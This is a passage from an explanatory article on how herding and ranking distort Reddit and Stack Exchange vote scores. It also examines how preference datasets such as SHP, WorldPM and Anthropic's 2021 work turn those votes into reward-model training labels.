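Despite this herding, the final totals reflected the stories' appeal about as well when vote counts were shown as when they were hidden. When the story with the most recent vote moved to the top, the correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. When everyone saw the same order, the correlation was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them, but the researchers couldn't distinguish this drop from chance. The order of the stories affected the correlation more than the counts did. None of these lists put the stories with the most votes first, so the experiment didn't test the full loop in which votes raise a story's rank and a higher rank brings it more votes.

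### Estimates from Stack Exchange records

Dev and colleagues studied voting on three Stack Exchange sites, English, Math and Super User, using records of about 1.9 million answers up to September 2017. They could not assign votes at random, so an ordinary regression of later votes on early ones would mix the influence of the early votes with the quality of the answers.

The researchers instead used instrumental variables, a method that economists developed for similar problems. For example, people who go to college tend to earn more, but they may also have more of the abilities that employers pay for. Growing up near a college makes attendance more likely. If it has no other connection with earnings, it can serve as an instrument, a source of differences in education that has nothing to do with ability. Suppose that people who live near a college are 10 percentage points more likely to attend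 and earn \$1,000 a year more on average. The extra attendance has to account for the whole difference, so college must add about \$10,000 a year for those who attend because they live nearby:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{difference in outcome}}{\text{difference in exposure}} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{0.10} = \$10{,}000$$

Dev and colleagues used the delay between a question and an answer, and the answer's place in the order of arrival, as instruments for early votes and position. An early answer has more time to collect initial votes and reach the top. They assumed that after the initial period, arriving early helped an answer only through those votes and that position. They rejected the day and hour of posting as instruments because these might affect later votes directly.

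They ended the initial period when a question's answers had received 5 percent of their eventual votes, and repeated the analysis with cutoffs of up to 30 percent. To separate the two influences, they first predicted each answer's early votes and position from the instruments, then estimated how later votes depended on those predictions. They also adjusted for the author's reputation, as a rough measure of expertise. The table gives the estimated effects on later votes with the 5 percent cutoff.

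| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Math | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression therefore overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated position bias by a factor of 1.9 on English and 1.4 on Super User, but hardly at all on Math. Each factor compares two estimates of the same influence. The factors do not show whether position matters more than early votes, because one step in position and one vote are different units.

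Dev and colleagues analysed reputation separately. They expected people who had answered popular questions to have collected more reputation and badges without necessarily being better at answering, so they used those questions' views, scores, comments and similar counts as instrumental variables. They rejected the number of answers a person had written because practice may improve a person's answers. Ordinary regression understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Gold badges had two to three times the effect of silver and bronze ones, while the reputation score itself had a small effect.

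Reputation adds a slower feedback loop that runs from one question to the next. Votes on past answers earn an author badges, and the badges help the author's later answers get votes. An author with badges may also get the first upvote on a new answer sooner, which ranks that answer higher from the start.

### How credible the instruments are

The estimates for early votes and position depend on the assumption that early and late answers do not differ in quality, but they might well differ. Experts may answer faster, and reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise, as Dev and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, quick answers would keep attracting votes because they were good, and the method would count some of those votes as effects of herding or position. But some people may answer late because the existing answers are poor, which would bias the estimates in the other direction.

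Early answers also have a better chance of being accepted, because the person who asked the question may tick the first answer that works. Readers see the tick, and Super User also pins the accepted answer to the top. An early answer can therefore gain later votes through the tick, even if its initial score was low. Pinning also means that the position readers saw sometimes differed from the one the researchers calculated from votes.

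The two instruments, delay and order of arrival, are closely related, since an answer that comes sooner usually also comes earlier in the order. Both tend to raise an answer's early votes and its position together, so the method has to separate these two influences using the smaller differences between the instruments. Because there are only as many instruments as influences, the researchers can't use one instrument to check the other.

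It is also puzzling that the position estimates are positive. Dev and colleagues number positions from 1 at the top of the page, so a positive estimate should mean that lower answers gain more votes later, which is the opposite of position bias. The researchers may have reversed the scale before running the regression, but if they did not, these estimates do not support their conclusion. The results for position therefore deserve less weight than those for early votes.

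The estimates of reputation's effect can be checked against each other because they come from five different instruments. If all five were valid and badges had the same effect on everyone's answers, the estimates should be similar. On Math, the estimated effect of gold badges ranged from 0.15, using the number of answers to an author's past questions, to 0.23, using the views of those questions, with margins of error of only about 0.002. Either some of the instruments are invalid or the effect of a badge varies a good deal between authors. One possible flaw is that a good answer can attract views to a question, so the popularity of past questions may partly reflect the author's ability. The finding that gold badges help is plausible, but the size of the effect, estimated as a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, is uncertain.

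### Herding compared with visibility

Hogg and Lerman still provide the best direct comparison. They found a twofold difference in votes between low and high counts and a fourfold difference between bad and good positions. Together these would make an eightfold difference. Position contributes two of the three doublings, so herding accounts for about a third of the distortion and visibility for the rest. This is a rough estimate for a list of 100 items, which most people do not read to the end.

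In a short list, herding can have a larger effect than position. When Burghardt and colleagues showed people just two answers, position raised the top answer's share from 50 percent to 52 percent, and the popularity label added another 7 points. Herding, or at least the label's effect on a top answer, caused most of the distortion because everyone could easily see both answers.

Stack Exchange is often closer to this second case. In Dev and colleagues' data, questions averaged about 2.4 answers on English, 1.5 on Super User and 1.4 on Math. When a question has two answers, visible scores and badges probably affect the preference pair more than differences in visibility do, unless the first answer is so long that readers never reach the second. In a Reddit thread with hundreds of comments, visibility probably matters more. This would fit the seeded-vote experiments, in which downvotes lowered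 scores on Reddit but not on the news site.

Visibility is easier to correct for in principle than herding, because a person who upvotes the top answer may still be giving an honest opinion of it. If researchers knew how many people had read each answer, they could divide its votes by its readers to estimate its appeal. This would not correct for herding, which changes how likely each reader is to upvote. Stack Exchange's public records include the number of views for each question, but not which answers each visitor read.

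## Whether vote scores agree with independent judgements

Herding and ranking make a preference label wrong only when they reverse the order of two answers. The damage to training therefore depends on how often the higher-scored answer is the one people would choose if each judged alone. Measuring this requires judgements from people who haven't seen the votes, and forums don't collect such judgements.

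### Independent choices between Reddit images

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) collected such judgements with an online game. In each of ten rounds, a player saw two images posted to the same subreddit, with their titles but without their scores. The player said which image they preferred and guessed which had received more upvotes on Reddit, and the game then revealed both scores. The guessing was mainly meant to make the game fun, and the researchers used the stated preferences to measure what people like.

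In early 2017, 2,660 people played a game in which they chose between two images. They made 20,674 choices across 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair. The images came from eight subreddits, ranging from r/pics, with 18.4 million subscribers, to r/photocritique, with 36,000. The game picked the pairs and placed the images left or right at random. Every pair included at least one image from the top quarter of its subreddit by score, because test players had complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard.

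The majority of players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68 percent of pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement rose to almost 90 percent when one image was in the top 5 percent of its subreddit and the other was in the bottom half. Among images that had all done well, differences in score did little to predict which one players preferred. Most pairs were closer in score, so the figure for wide gaps comes from few pairs.

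Reddit's scores matched the majority in about 60 percent of the pairs that divided players most and about 75 percent of those on which they largely agreed. The second figure is more worrying for anyone using votes as labels, because scores often disagreed with the majority even when it was large. Scores were also less accurate in larger subreddits, where posts depend more on ranking to be seen, but eight subreddits are too few to establish a pattern.

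### How much of the mismatch comes from the votes

Glenski and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to social influence and ranking. Sampling error must also contribute, because the majority among 50 players is only an estimate of what all potential players prefer. If 55 percent of all potential players prefer one image, a sample of 51 will produce a majority for it only about 76 percent of the time. Even a perfect score would therefore have disagreed with the game on many close pairs, so 68 percent probably understates how often Reddit's scores identify the more popular image.

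The players' tastes may also have differed from the voters'. Many players came from a subreddit for web games, and they judged the images months or years after the votes. But heavy Reddit users were no better at guessing the scores than people who didn't use the site, which suggests that familiarity with Reddit's tastes made little difference.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, reanalysed the players' choices. They calculated that Reddit's scores predicted another person's choice as well as 2.39 independent people would. The scores were therefore more informative than a poll of two people but less so than a poll of three. Most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

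That is little information from a thousand votes, but the label is free, and on these images the vote score was more informative than the one independent judgement a developer gets by paying one annotator per pair. Vote scores may compare less favourably on forum answers, because judging a picture takes no special knowledge, while a paid annotator can spend time checking an answer's claims.

No study described here has repeated the game with answers instead of images. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) used the tone of readers' comments and ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as stand-ins for the unknown quality of Stack Exchange answers. There is indirect evidence that votes on text partly agree with independent judgement. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020) trained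 models on 133 million pairs drawn from Reddit feedback and combined them with a model that scored how human a reply looked. Human judges preferred the machine-written replies chosen this way. The result doesn't show how often votes and judges agree on a particular pair, or how much the human-likeness model contributed.

### Estimating quality from voting records

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, reached a more favourable conclusion about votes. He studied links on several subreddits and on Hacker News, a technology news site where users can upvote stories but not downvote them. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the same number of users saw each article and nobody saw any scores.

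To estimate this, Stoddard recorded each article's votes and position every ten minutes for about two weeks. His model assumes that the number of votes article i receives in interval t follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with the average

$$\text{expected votes}_{it} = \exp\left(q_i + p_{it} + \beta_1\,\text{age}_{it} + \beta_2 \log S_{it}\right)$$

Here q is the article's quality, p is the effect of its position and S is the displayed score. The terms are added inside the exponential, so their effects multiply. For example, if position 30 gets a third as many views as position 10, an article that collects 4 votes at position 30 has the same estimated quality as one of the same age and score that collects 12 at position 10.

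Stoddard checked the method on data from Music Lab, where one group of listeners could not see download counts, so their downloads independently measure each song's appeal. The model used only data from the groups that could see the counts. It predicted too few total downloads for the group that couldn't, but got the proportions between songs about right.

His data also contain a clear example of luck. He selected Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes within half an hour of posting. Whether they started on the first or second page depended mostly on what else was on the site at that moment. The median final score was 35 for articles that started on the first page and 5 for those that started on the second.

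Despite such accidents, estimated quality correlated fairly well with final score, with rank correlations ranging from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. Few mediocre articles became very popular, but articles of similar quality often had very different scores.

These correlations can be compared with the results of the game. If quality and score roughly follow a joint bell curve, a rank correlation ρ implies that the share of random pairs in which the better item has the higher score is

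$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

This gives 69 percent for r/worldnews and 80 percent for Hacker News. On r/pics, which also appears in the game, the correlation of 0.63 implies 72 percent. The two studies' numbers are close, although Stoddard called the relationship surprisingly strong and *GuessTheKarma*, which he co-wrote three years later, called scores relatively poor predictors of preference.

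But Stoddard's figures are probably too high. He estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score, so any herding the model fails to remove raises both the estimate and the score. For r/pics and r/news, he dropped the displayed score from the model because including it gave implausible results, such as more views for positions 200 to 300 than for the top 50. His quality estimates for those articles therefore still include some herding. Glenski and colleagues add that without independent judgements from Reddit itself, nobody can say how well such a model must fit before its estimates can be trusted.

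The data also leave out articles that readers ignored. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking, so Stoddard limits his conclusion to articles that got a reasonable amount of attention. That conclusion does not cover a dataset that pairs popular answers with barely noticed ones.

### An experiment in which visible votes helped

Both studies treat popularity among independent voters as the standard. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) object in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* that what people like when they vote alone isn't necessarily good, and that seeing other people's votes might help a crowd choose better. They tested this on explanations for students, where they could measure quality by how much readers learned.

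They ran two short courses, one in programming and one in art styles, with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. For each course, ten people answered practice questions and explained their answers. Groups of 25 other people then upvoted the explanations they thought were good. Three of these groups saw the running vote totals, with the most upvoted explanations at the top. A fourth saw no totals and read the explanations in random order.

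For each voting group, about 100 new participants then studied the two explanations that the group had upvoted most in each lesson. They took a test and, at the end, rated their skill before and after the course from 0 to 4. Other participants read explanations that the researchers had either picked or drawn at random.

Participants who read the explanations chosen with visible votes reported learning significantly more than those who read the ones chosen with hidden votes. They also reported learning more than those who read the researchers' picks, but that difference is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The visible-vote readers also had higher average test scores than the hidden-vote readers, but chance could explain the difference. Professors who graded the explanations saw no clear difference between the visible-vote and hidden-vote choices, but graded the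 researchers' picks significantly higher than the visible-vote choices.

Visible votes therefore had a clear advantage only in how much people felt they had learned. A fluent explanation can give readers that feeling without improving their answers. Each course also had just one hidden-vote group, and everyone in it read the same explanations, so a few unlucky choices by 25 voters could have lowered the ratings of all 100 readers. The researchers adjusted for differences between groups, but with only one such group per course, they had little to base the adjustment on.

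Visible votes may still have helped, perhaps by directing attention. With ten explanations to read in random order, 25 hurried voters may scatter their upvotes, and the top two could win by luck. Sorting by votes gets more people to read the promising ones. Celis and colleagues expected something like this but say their results leave the mechanism unclear. The experiment does show that a label could agree well with independent votes and still be of little use to a reader, or the reverse.

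### When following others pools information and when it compounds error

Copying other voters can make individual voters more accurate while making the crowd less accurate. Suppose 11 readers choose between two answers, and each has a 70 percent chance of picking the better one alone. If all 11 vote independently, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. If only the first three vote independently and the other eight copy the majority of those three, each of the eight is right 78 percent of the time, up from 70. But the crowd's majority is also right only 78 percent of the time, because it reflects just three independent judgements.

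In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes was larger. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases over eight sessions when people voted independently. When people voted in turn and saw earlier choices, the number fell to 160, even though individual votes became more accurate on average.

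The researchers' model explains why some early mistakes last. Let d be the share of people who would get a question wrong alone, m the share of votes so far that are correct, and s the strength of influence. The odds that the next voter is right are

$$\frac{1-d}{d}\; e^{\,s(2m-1)}$$

If earlier voters are evenly split, m is one half and the next voter chooses as if alone. Suppose 30 percent of people get a question wrong when answering alone. With s = 3, a unanimous record multiplies the odds of choosing its answer by about 20, and a large crowd still ends up about 98 percent correct whatever the first votes were. With s = 4, the multiplier is about 55, and the crowd can settle at either 99 percent or 7 percent correct. These values of s are illustrative and were not measured from forum voters.

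In an online version of the experiment, 100 people answered each question one after another. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, the EUI, reports that the crowd eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but that a wrong early majority on hard questions lasted through all 100 votes.

Seeing other people's votes helped on some questions that most people got wrong alone. The 100-person groups reached a correct majority 30 percent of the time when votes were visible, compared with 9 percent when they were not. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early votes for the right answer may have made others look at the question differently. Each participant saw only about three such questions on average, and the smaller online groups did not benefit.

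Social influence can also affect votes differently from numerical estimates. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) describes a team deciding whether to buy software for $100,000 or build it at an unknown cost, which is actually lower. After a discussion, the team's average estimate of the building cost could fall from $132,500 to $120,000, closer to the truth, while the share voting against building rose from 60 to 80 percent. People who exchange estimates can move part of the way towards one another, but voters can only switch sides. Those in the minority are more likely to switch, so the majority usually grows whether or not it is right.

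Forum votes are of this second kind, since voters cannot cast fractional votes. In many experiments, exchanging opinions is useful because everyone commits to a judgement before seeing anyone else's. Forums lack this safeguard. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) found in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* that the effect of social influence depends on how far influence is concentrated in a few people and on how the first estimates are distributed. On a forum, the earliest voters can influence everyone who votes after them.

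### Whether an influenced vote is still a preference

Knowing how often votes and independent judgements disagree doesn't tell a developer which to prefer. Celis and colleagues see no reason to assume that popularity among isolated voters is the better standard. People acquire most of their tastes around other people, and someone who learns to enjoy a kind of story from other fans really does enjoy it.

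Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, take a similar view of votes, prizes and editors' decisions, comparing learning from them to the way an academic learns what a field values by watching which papers it accepts and rewards. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, including upvotes on Reddit stories and Stack Exchange answers.

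Spangher and colleagues trained one model on the texts themselves and another on scores for criteria that a person could write down, such as whether a story reads well aloud. The written criteria captured only 57 percent of the preference that the text-trained model could predict for stories rated by crowds, but all of it for best-of lists chosen by experts. The researchers consider this consistent with the idea that groups share norms their members can't fully put into words. If so, asking isolated individuals might miss part of what a community values.

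The result shows that votes follow patterns in the text, because a model can't predict accidents of early voting from the text alone, but it doesn't show that most voters cared about those patterns. If the first few voters like dramatic openings and everyone else follows, a model will learn that dramatic openings earn upvotes, even if only those first few voters liked them.

The opposing view is that a vote cast because of other votes counts somebody else's opinion a second time. Hogg and Lerman's participants fit this view because they seem to have used vote counts to save effort. Stanford's documentation describes its labels as real collective preferences but warns that models trained on them may not carry over to settings where people vote independently. It adds that nobody knows whether herding changes a user's preference temporarily or permanently, and credits Stoddard with raising the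 issue.

Reddit doesn't show who cast a vote, so voters probably have little reason to vote with the majority just to fit in. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), Huang, Kendrick and Yu asked students to rate the attractiveness of faces, told them how a group of peers had supposedly rated each one, and had them rate the faces again between one day and three months later. The peers' ratings affected the students' ratings for up to three days, but no longer. The researchers concluded that the students had briefly changed their minds rather than just complied.

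If opinions about forum posts behave like the students' ratings of faces, an influenced vote reflects the reader's opinion when it is cast but no longer does a week later. Most votes are cast within that week. In Stoddard's data, more than 95 percent of articles had received over 90 percent of their votes within 12 hours. But influence may last longer on a forum than it did with faces, which gave the students no arguments to weigh, because a reader who follows the crowd to a good answer may find an argument there that stays convincing.

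It is also not entirely clear what an upvote expresses. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey of Reddit users, participants said they were likely to upvote 83.0 percent of the views they shared and 65.4 percent of those they disagreed with. Many upvotes may mean that the voter thought a comment was worth adding to the discussion, not that they would want to receive it as an answer.

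### What each reading implies for training an assistant

If herding changes preferences only temporarily, a vote label partly records opinions that voters would soon drop, so developers should give little weight to the votes of people who followed others.

If the change is permanent, its cause matters. A reader might look at the steel-wool answer again because of its high score and notice that it explains how to protect the pan afterwards. That reader would still prefer the answer with the score hidden, and someone who got the same text from an assistant might prefer it for the same reason. Another reader might come to like the answer because it is popular. This preference is equally real, but the assistant's user has never seen the votes that produced it. With different early votes, the forum might have come to prefer vinegar, just as different songs became hits in different Music Lab worlds.

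The right standard also depends on what the model is for. A model that predicts what a subreddit will upvote should learn from influenced votes, because those are what it predicts. A general assistant usually answers one person at a time and shows no score beside its answer, so its users are in much the same position as GuessTheKarma players. Independent judgement is the better standard for such an assistant on questions of taste. It isn't enough on questions of fact, since only 9 percent of majorities among independent voters were correct on Frey and van de Rijt's hardest questions.

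To test whether forum voters' preferences last, researchers could ask people who had upvoted an answer to compare it with a competing answer a week later, with both scores hidden, and count how many still chose it. They could repeat the test with people who had first compared the same two answers without seeing scores, to measure how many change their minds anyway.

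## How datasets turn vote scores into preference pairs

Dataset builders can see each answer's text, final score and posting time in public records and, on Stack Exchange, whether the asker accepted it. They have to use this information to decide which pairs to use and which answer in each pair to label as preferred.

Suppose the question about the rusty pan now has four answers:

| Answer | Posted | Vote score | Accepted |
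|---|---|---|---|
| Steel wool | 9:00 | 40 | No |
| Potato and salt | 9:10 | 3 | No |
| Vinegar | 9:40 | 12 | Yes |
| Electrolysis | 11:00 | 14 | No |

Four answers make six possible pairs. The construction rules differ enough that one of these pairs gets opposite labels in different datasets.

### Anthropic's logarithmic scores

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used forum votes to reduce the number of human labels a reward model needs. They trained the model first on millions of preference pairs from public websites, then on a few thousand to tens of thousands of pairs for a particular task.

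For Stack Exchange, they converted each answer's vote score s into a compressed score c:

$$c = \text{round}\left(\log_2(1+s)\right) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer with a negative vote score gets −1. The paper defines s as the number of upvotes, but presumably means upvotes minus downvotes, since a count of upvotes can't be negative. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different compressed scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions that had no such pair. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

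In the example, steel wool gets 5, because log₂ 41 is about 5.4. Potato gets 2 and electrolysis gets 4. Vinegar gets 5, with 4 for its votes and 1 for acceptance. Steel wool and vinegar therefore tie and can't form a pair, despite their vote scores of 40 and 12. Vinegar beats electrolysis, although electrolysis has more votes. The other four pairs follow the vote scores. One of the five usable pairs enters the dataset.

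The rounding puts all scores from 11 to 21 in one band and those from 22 to 44 in the next, so a few herded votes seldom decide the label between two popular answers unless one is at the edge of a band. But at the bottom of the scale, vote scores of 0, 1 and 2 become compressed scores of 0, 1 and 2, so one early upvote is enough to create a pair. Low scores are common. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than 10 upvotes and many have none.

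Acceptance counts for a lot under this formula. Adding 1 to a base-2 logarithm is equivalent to doubling 1 + s, so if an answer already has a dozen votes, the asker's acceptance can be worth about a dozen more. The asker is the person who had the problem, which is a reason to value their acceptance, but it is still one person's judgement.

For Reddit, Askell and colleagues paired comments that replied to the same post or comment, and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They made 1.1 million training pairs from subreddits they considered high-quality. They describe no adjustment for posting time. They also included each commenter's alias in the model's input, which most reward models don't receive. If the aliases were Reddit usernames, the model could have learned to favour particular users as well as particular kinds of writing.

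A third set, with 1.4 million pairs, came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, which involve no votes. Stack Exchange supplied about 70 percent of the pairs across all three sources.

Before training, they also split each comparison into two separate judgements, because this prepared the model better for other tasks. In the pair where steel wool beats electrolysis, the model learns to score the steel-wool answer higher when it follows the word "good" than when it follows "bad", and to do the reverse for the electrolysis answer. This turns a relative label into an absolute one. The electrolysis answer has 14 votes and may be good advice, but the model learns to score it as bad because the sampled alternative has 40.

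### Stanford Human Preferences

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits where people ask questions. About a quarter of the pairs come from two of them, r/AskCulinary and r/AskBaking. Stanford chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where readers value helpful answers and where answers have some objective basis.

Reddit makes it difficult to retrieve more than a subreddit's 1,000 top posts. The researchers started with those posts and searched for the 25 most similar to each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. The dataset therefore favours popular threads. These have more voters, which reduces ordinary sampling error, but it is also harder for a comment in them to reach a visible position.

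A post needs a score of at least 10 to enter the dataset, and each comment needs at least 2. Since Reddit scores start at 1, a comment with a score of 2 has one more upvote than downvotes. The comment minimum excludes comments that nobody voted on and many that ranked low because of an early downvote, which keeps some of the worst effects of chance on ranking out of the labels. A pair with scores of 3 and 2 still qualifies, although the scores differ by only one vote.

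SHP also has a rule about posting times, because earlier comments have longer to collect votes. Stanford's documentation states this rule in two contradictory ways. According to the introduction, a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher, but according to the numbered selection criteria, the preferred comment was posted no later than the other.

The `seconds_difference` field in the data shows that the preferred comment is the later one, unless both appeared in the same second. The field records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and it is never negative. Two sample records in the documentation of *SHP-2*, the dataset's successor, are consistent with this. In one, the preferred comment came 2 seconds later and scored 340 against 166. In the other, it came about 6.4 hours later and scored 5 against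 2. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the numbered criteria would keep the pairs that Stanford meant to drop, and vice versa.

In the example thread, the timestamp rule keeps three of the six possible pairs: vinegar over potato, electrolysis over potato, and electrolysis over vinegar. Steel wool appears in none of them. It was posted first and scored highest, so no later answer beat it, and the rule excludes its wins because it had a head start.

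### What the timestamp rule removes

In Hogg and Lerman's terms, a comment's votes are roughly its number of readers, n, times its appeal, a. If the later comment has more votes than the earlier one, then

$$n_{\text{later}} \times a_{\text{later}} > n_{\text{earlier}} \times a_{\text{earlier}}$$

If a later comment outscores an earlier one without having had more readers, it must be more appealing. Keeping only pairs in which the later comment scored higher therefore removes those in which the earlier comment may have won only because it was visible for longer.

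Early comments can gain more votes than their extra time alone would give them. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) examines comments in online mental health communities and simulates votes arriving evenly over time, with each going to a random comment among those already posted. Real votes favoured early comments even more than the simulated ones did, although the earliest comments were of lower quality. A likely reason is that early comments also tended to rank higher. A later comment usually has both less time to collect votes and a lower rank, so if it outscores an earlier one, that is better evidence of quality than the same lead would be for the earlier comment.

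Stack Exchange provides some further support. The site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, and in random order after that. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that voters were up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random. But when a page had many answers, voters tended to choose newer ones, perhaps because a newer answer with the same score had earned it in less time, which is the reasoning behind Stanford's rule. An earlier study of the same change pooled all the data and found no significant position bias, so the effect probably depends on how many answers a page has.

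### What the timestamp rule leaves in

The rule assumes that the later comment had no more readers than the earlier one, but a few lucky early upvotes can make this false. Suppose two comments are equally good, and each gets an upvote from one in 50 of its readers. The earlier comment gets 2 upvotes from 100 readers before the later one appears. The later comment happens to get 3 quick upvotes and moves to the top. The next 1,000 visitors all read the top comment, and half of them also read the one below. The later comment gains 20 more upvotes and the earlier one gains 10, for final totals of 23 and 12.

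SHP would label the later comment as preferred, with nearly twice the votes, although the two are equally good. The earlier comment was on the page for longer but had only about 600 readers. Glenski and Weninger explain that Reddit ranks a comment against others that reply to the same post or comment. SHP uses only direct replies to a post, so both comments in a pair compete for the same positions. Herding can produce a similar result without any change of rank if the three quick upvotes make later readers more likely to upvote the comment too.

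The rule may even select for this kind of luck when two comments are close in quality. When the earlier comment is slightly better, it usually gets more votes, and the rule discards the pair. The rule keeps such a pair only when the later, slightly worse comment ends up ahead, so every pair of this type in the dataset has the wrong label. The dataset also includes close pairs in which the later comment is better and wins. The overall error rate depends on how many pairs of each type there are and on how often early votes reverse the order.

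As another side effect, any wording that reveals which comment came later also reveals the label. A late comment might begin by disagreeing with the other answers or by adding something they left out. A reward model could learn to score such openings higher even if readers don't prefer them. Spangher and colleagues screen their own data for a related problem. They test whether a feature of a text carries information from outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted, and treat the feature as spurious if it does.

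A single comment that benefits from early votes can also affect many labels. Stanford collected up to 50 comments per post, which can form 1,225 pairs before the other conditions apply, and each comment can be in 49 of them. If early votes lifted a comment above better ones, the resulting errors all favour the same text, so they don't cancel out. Stanford suggests limiting the number of pairs from each post and keeping only pairs with a high score ratio. In one experiment, it used at most five pairs per post. In the example, a minimum ratio of 2 would remove the pair that prefers electrolysis to vinegar, which has a ratio of about 1.2, and keep the two pairs with potato.

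### Stanford's warning and the larger SHP-2

Posting times can't show how people would have voted without seeing the scores. Stanford, citing Muchnik and colleagues, warns that its labels may differ from a sum of independent votes. It also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, because most comments cite no sources. The heavily moderated r/AskHistorians is an exception, but it supplies fewer than 1 percent of the pairs.

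Its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, has separate folders for Reddit and Stack Exchange. It contains 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, about twelve times as many as the original. It uses the same timestamp rule, but the minimum scores are lower for Stack Exchange, where even answers with negative scores can qualify. Stack Exchange records link to the authors' profiles, where researchers could look up reputation and badges, but these may have changed since people voted.

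### WorldPM's net votes

Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, used a simpler rule to build the roughly 15 million Stack Exchange pairs in WorldPM. They subtracted an answer's downvotes from its upvotes and added one vote if the asker had accepted it. They then sampled two answers to the same question with different totals and labelled the one with the higher total as preferred. They had also collected votes from Reddit and Quora, but chose Stack Exchange after comparing models trained on 800,000 pairs from each site.

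They describe no rule about posting times, so all six pairs in the example thread are usable. Steel wool has a vote total of 40, electrolysis 14, vinegar 13 and potato 3. Steel wool wins three of the pairs, and its total includes any advantage it got from being posted first.

The table shows how each rule treats the example. Each cell gives the preferred answer.

| Possible pair | Askell and colleagues | SHP | WorldPM |
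|---|---|---|---|
| Steel wool and vinegar | No pair (tied) | No pair | Steel wool |
| Steel wool and electrolysis | Steel wool | No pair | Steel wool |
| Steel wool and potato | Steel wool | No pair | Steel wool |
| Electrolysis and vinegar | Vinegar | Electrolysis | Electrolysis |
| Vinegar and potato | Vinegar | Vinegar | Vinegar |
| Electrolysis and potato | Electrolysis | Electrolysis | Electrolysis |

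(Reddit has no accepted answers, so the SHP column ignores the tick.)

Electrolysis and vinegar get opposite labels because Askell and colleagues give acceptance much more weight. Neither paper explains how many votes acceptance should be worth. Spangher and colleagues avoid the question in their dataset by treating acceptance, which the asker decides, as a separate prediction target from votes, which reflect the community's judgement.

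WorldPM accepts any difference in votes, however small. Its builders considered whether answers with 1 and 2 votes were too similar to compare, but found that models trained on small differences performed about as well as those trained on large ones. In one sample pair, with scores of 11 and 8, the asker wants to start freelancing as a web developer without learning server programming. The preferred answer mostly explains why some server knowledge is necessary, while the other recommends building a portfolio by making sample pages for family friends and volunteer organisations. Either answer could reasonably be the more helpful one, and four more upvotes for the second would have reversed the label.

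Wang and colleagues first suspected that forum votes were very noisy, and used existing reward models to filter out pairs whose labels looked wrong. They later argued against such filtering because it teaches the new model the old model's preferences. They think apparent contradictions in the votes reflect genuine human preferences. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the votes were independent. If the order of two answers depends on which one got the first upvote, similar pairs can get contradictory labels even when all voters have the same preferences.

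### Vote data in current training mixtures

Some recent reward models still train on votes, usually as a small part of a larger mixture. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses a public mixture of about 796,000 pairs from the open-source project RLHFlow. SHP contributes 93,301 of these pairs, or 12 percent. The largest part is UltraFeedback, with 340,025 pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4.

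Other projects keep the forum text but replace the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million public preference pairs to train a series of reward models. One source was Preference 700K, an earlier mixture that includes SHP. Human annotators and language models relabelled its pairs, so the votes no longer determined the labels. Forum data can't make up much of the total, because over 99 percent of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models.

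Some developers don't use votes at all. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was trained on 82,000 pairs. The listed sources, none of which is a forum, are two human-annotated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and pairs that the developers generated or collected in-house.

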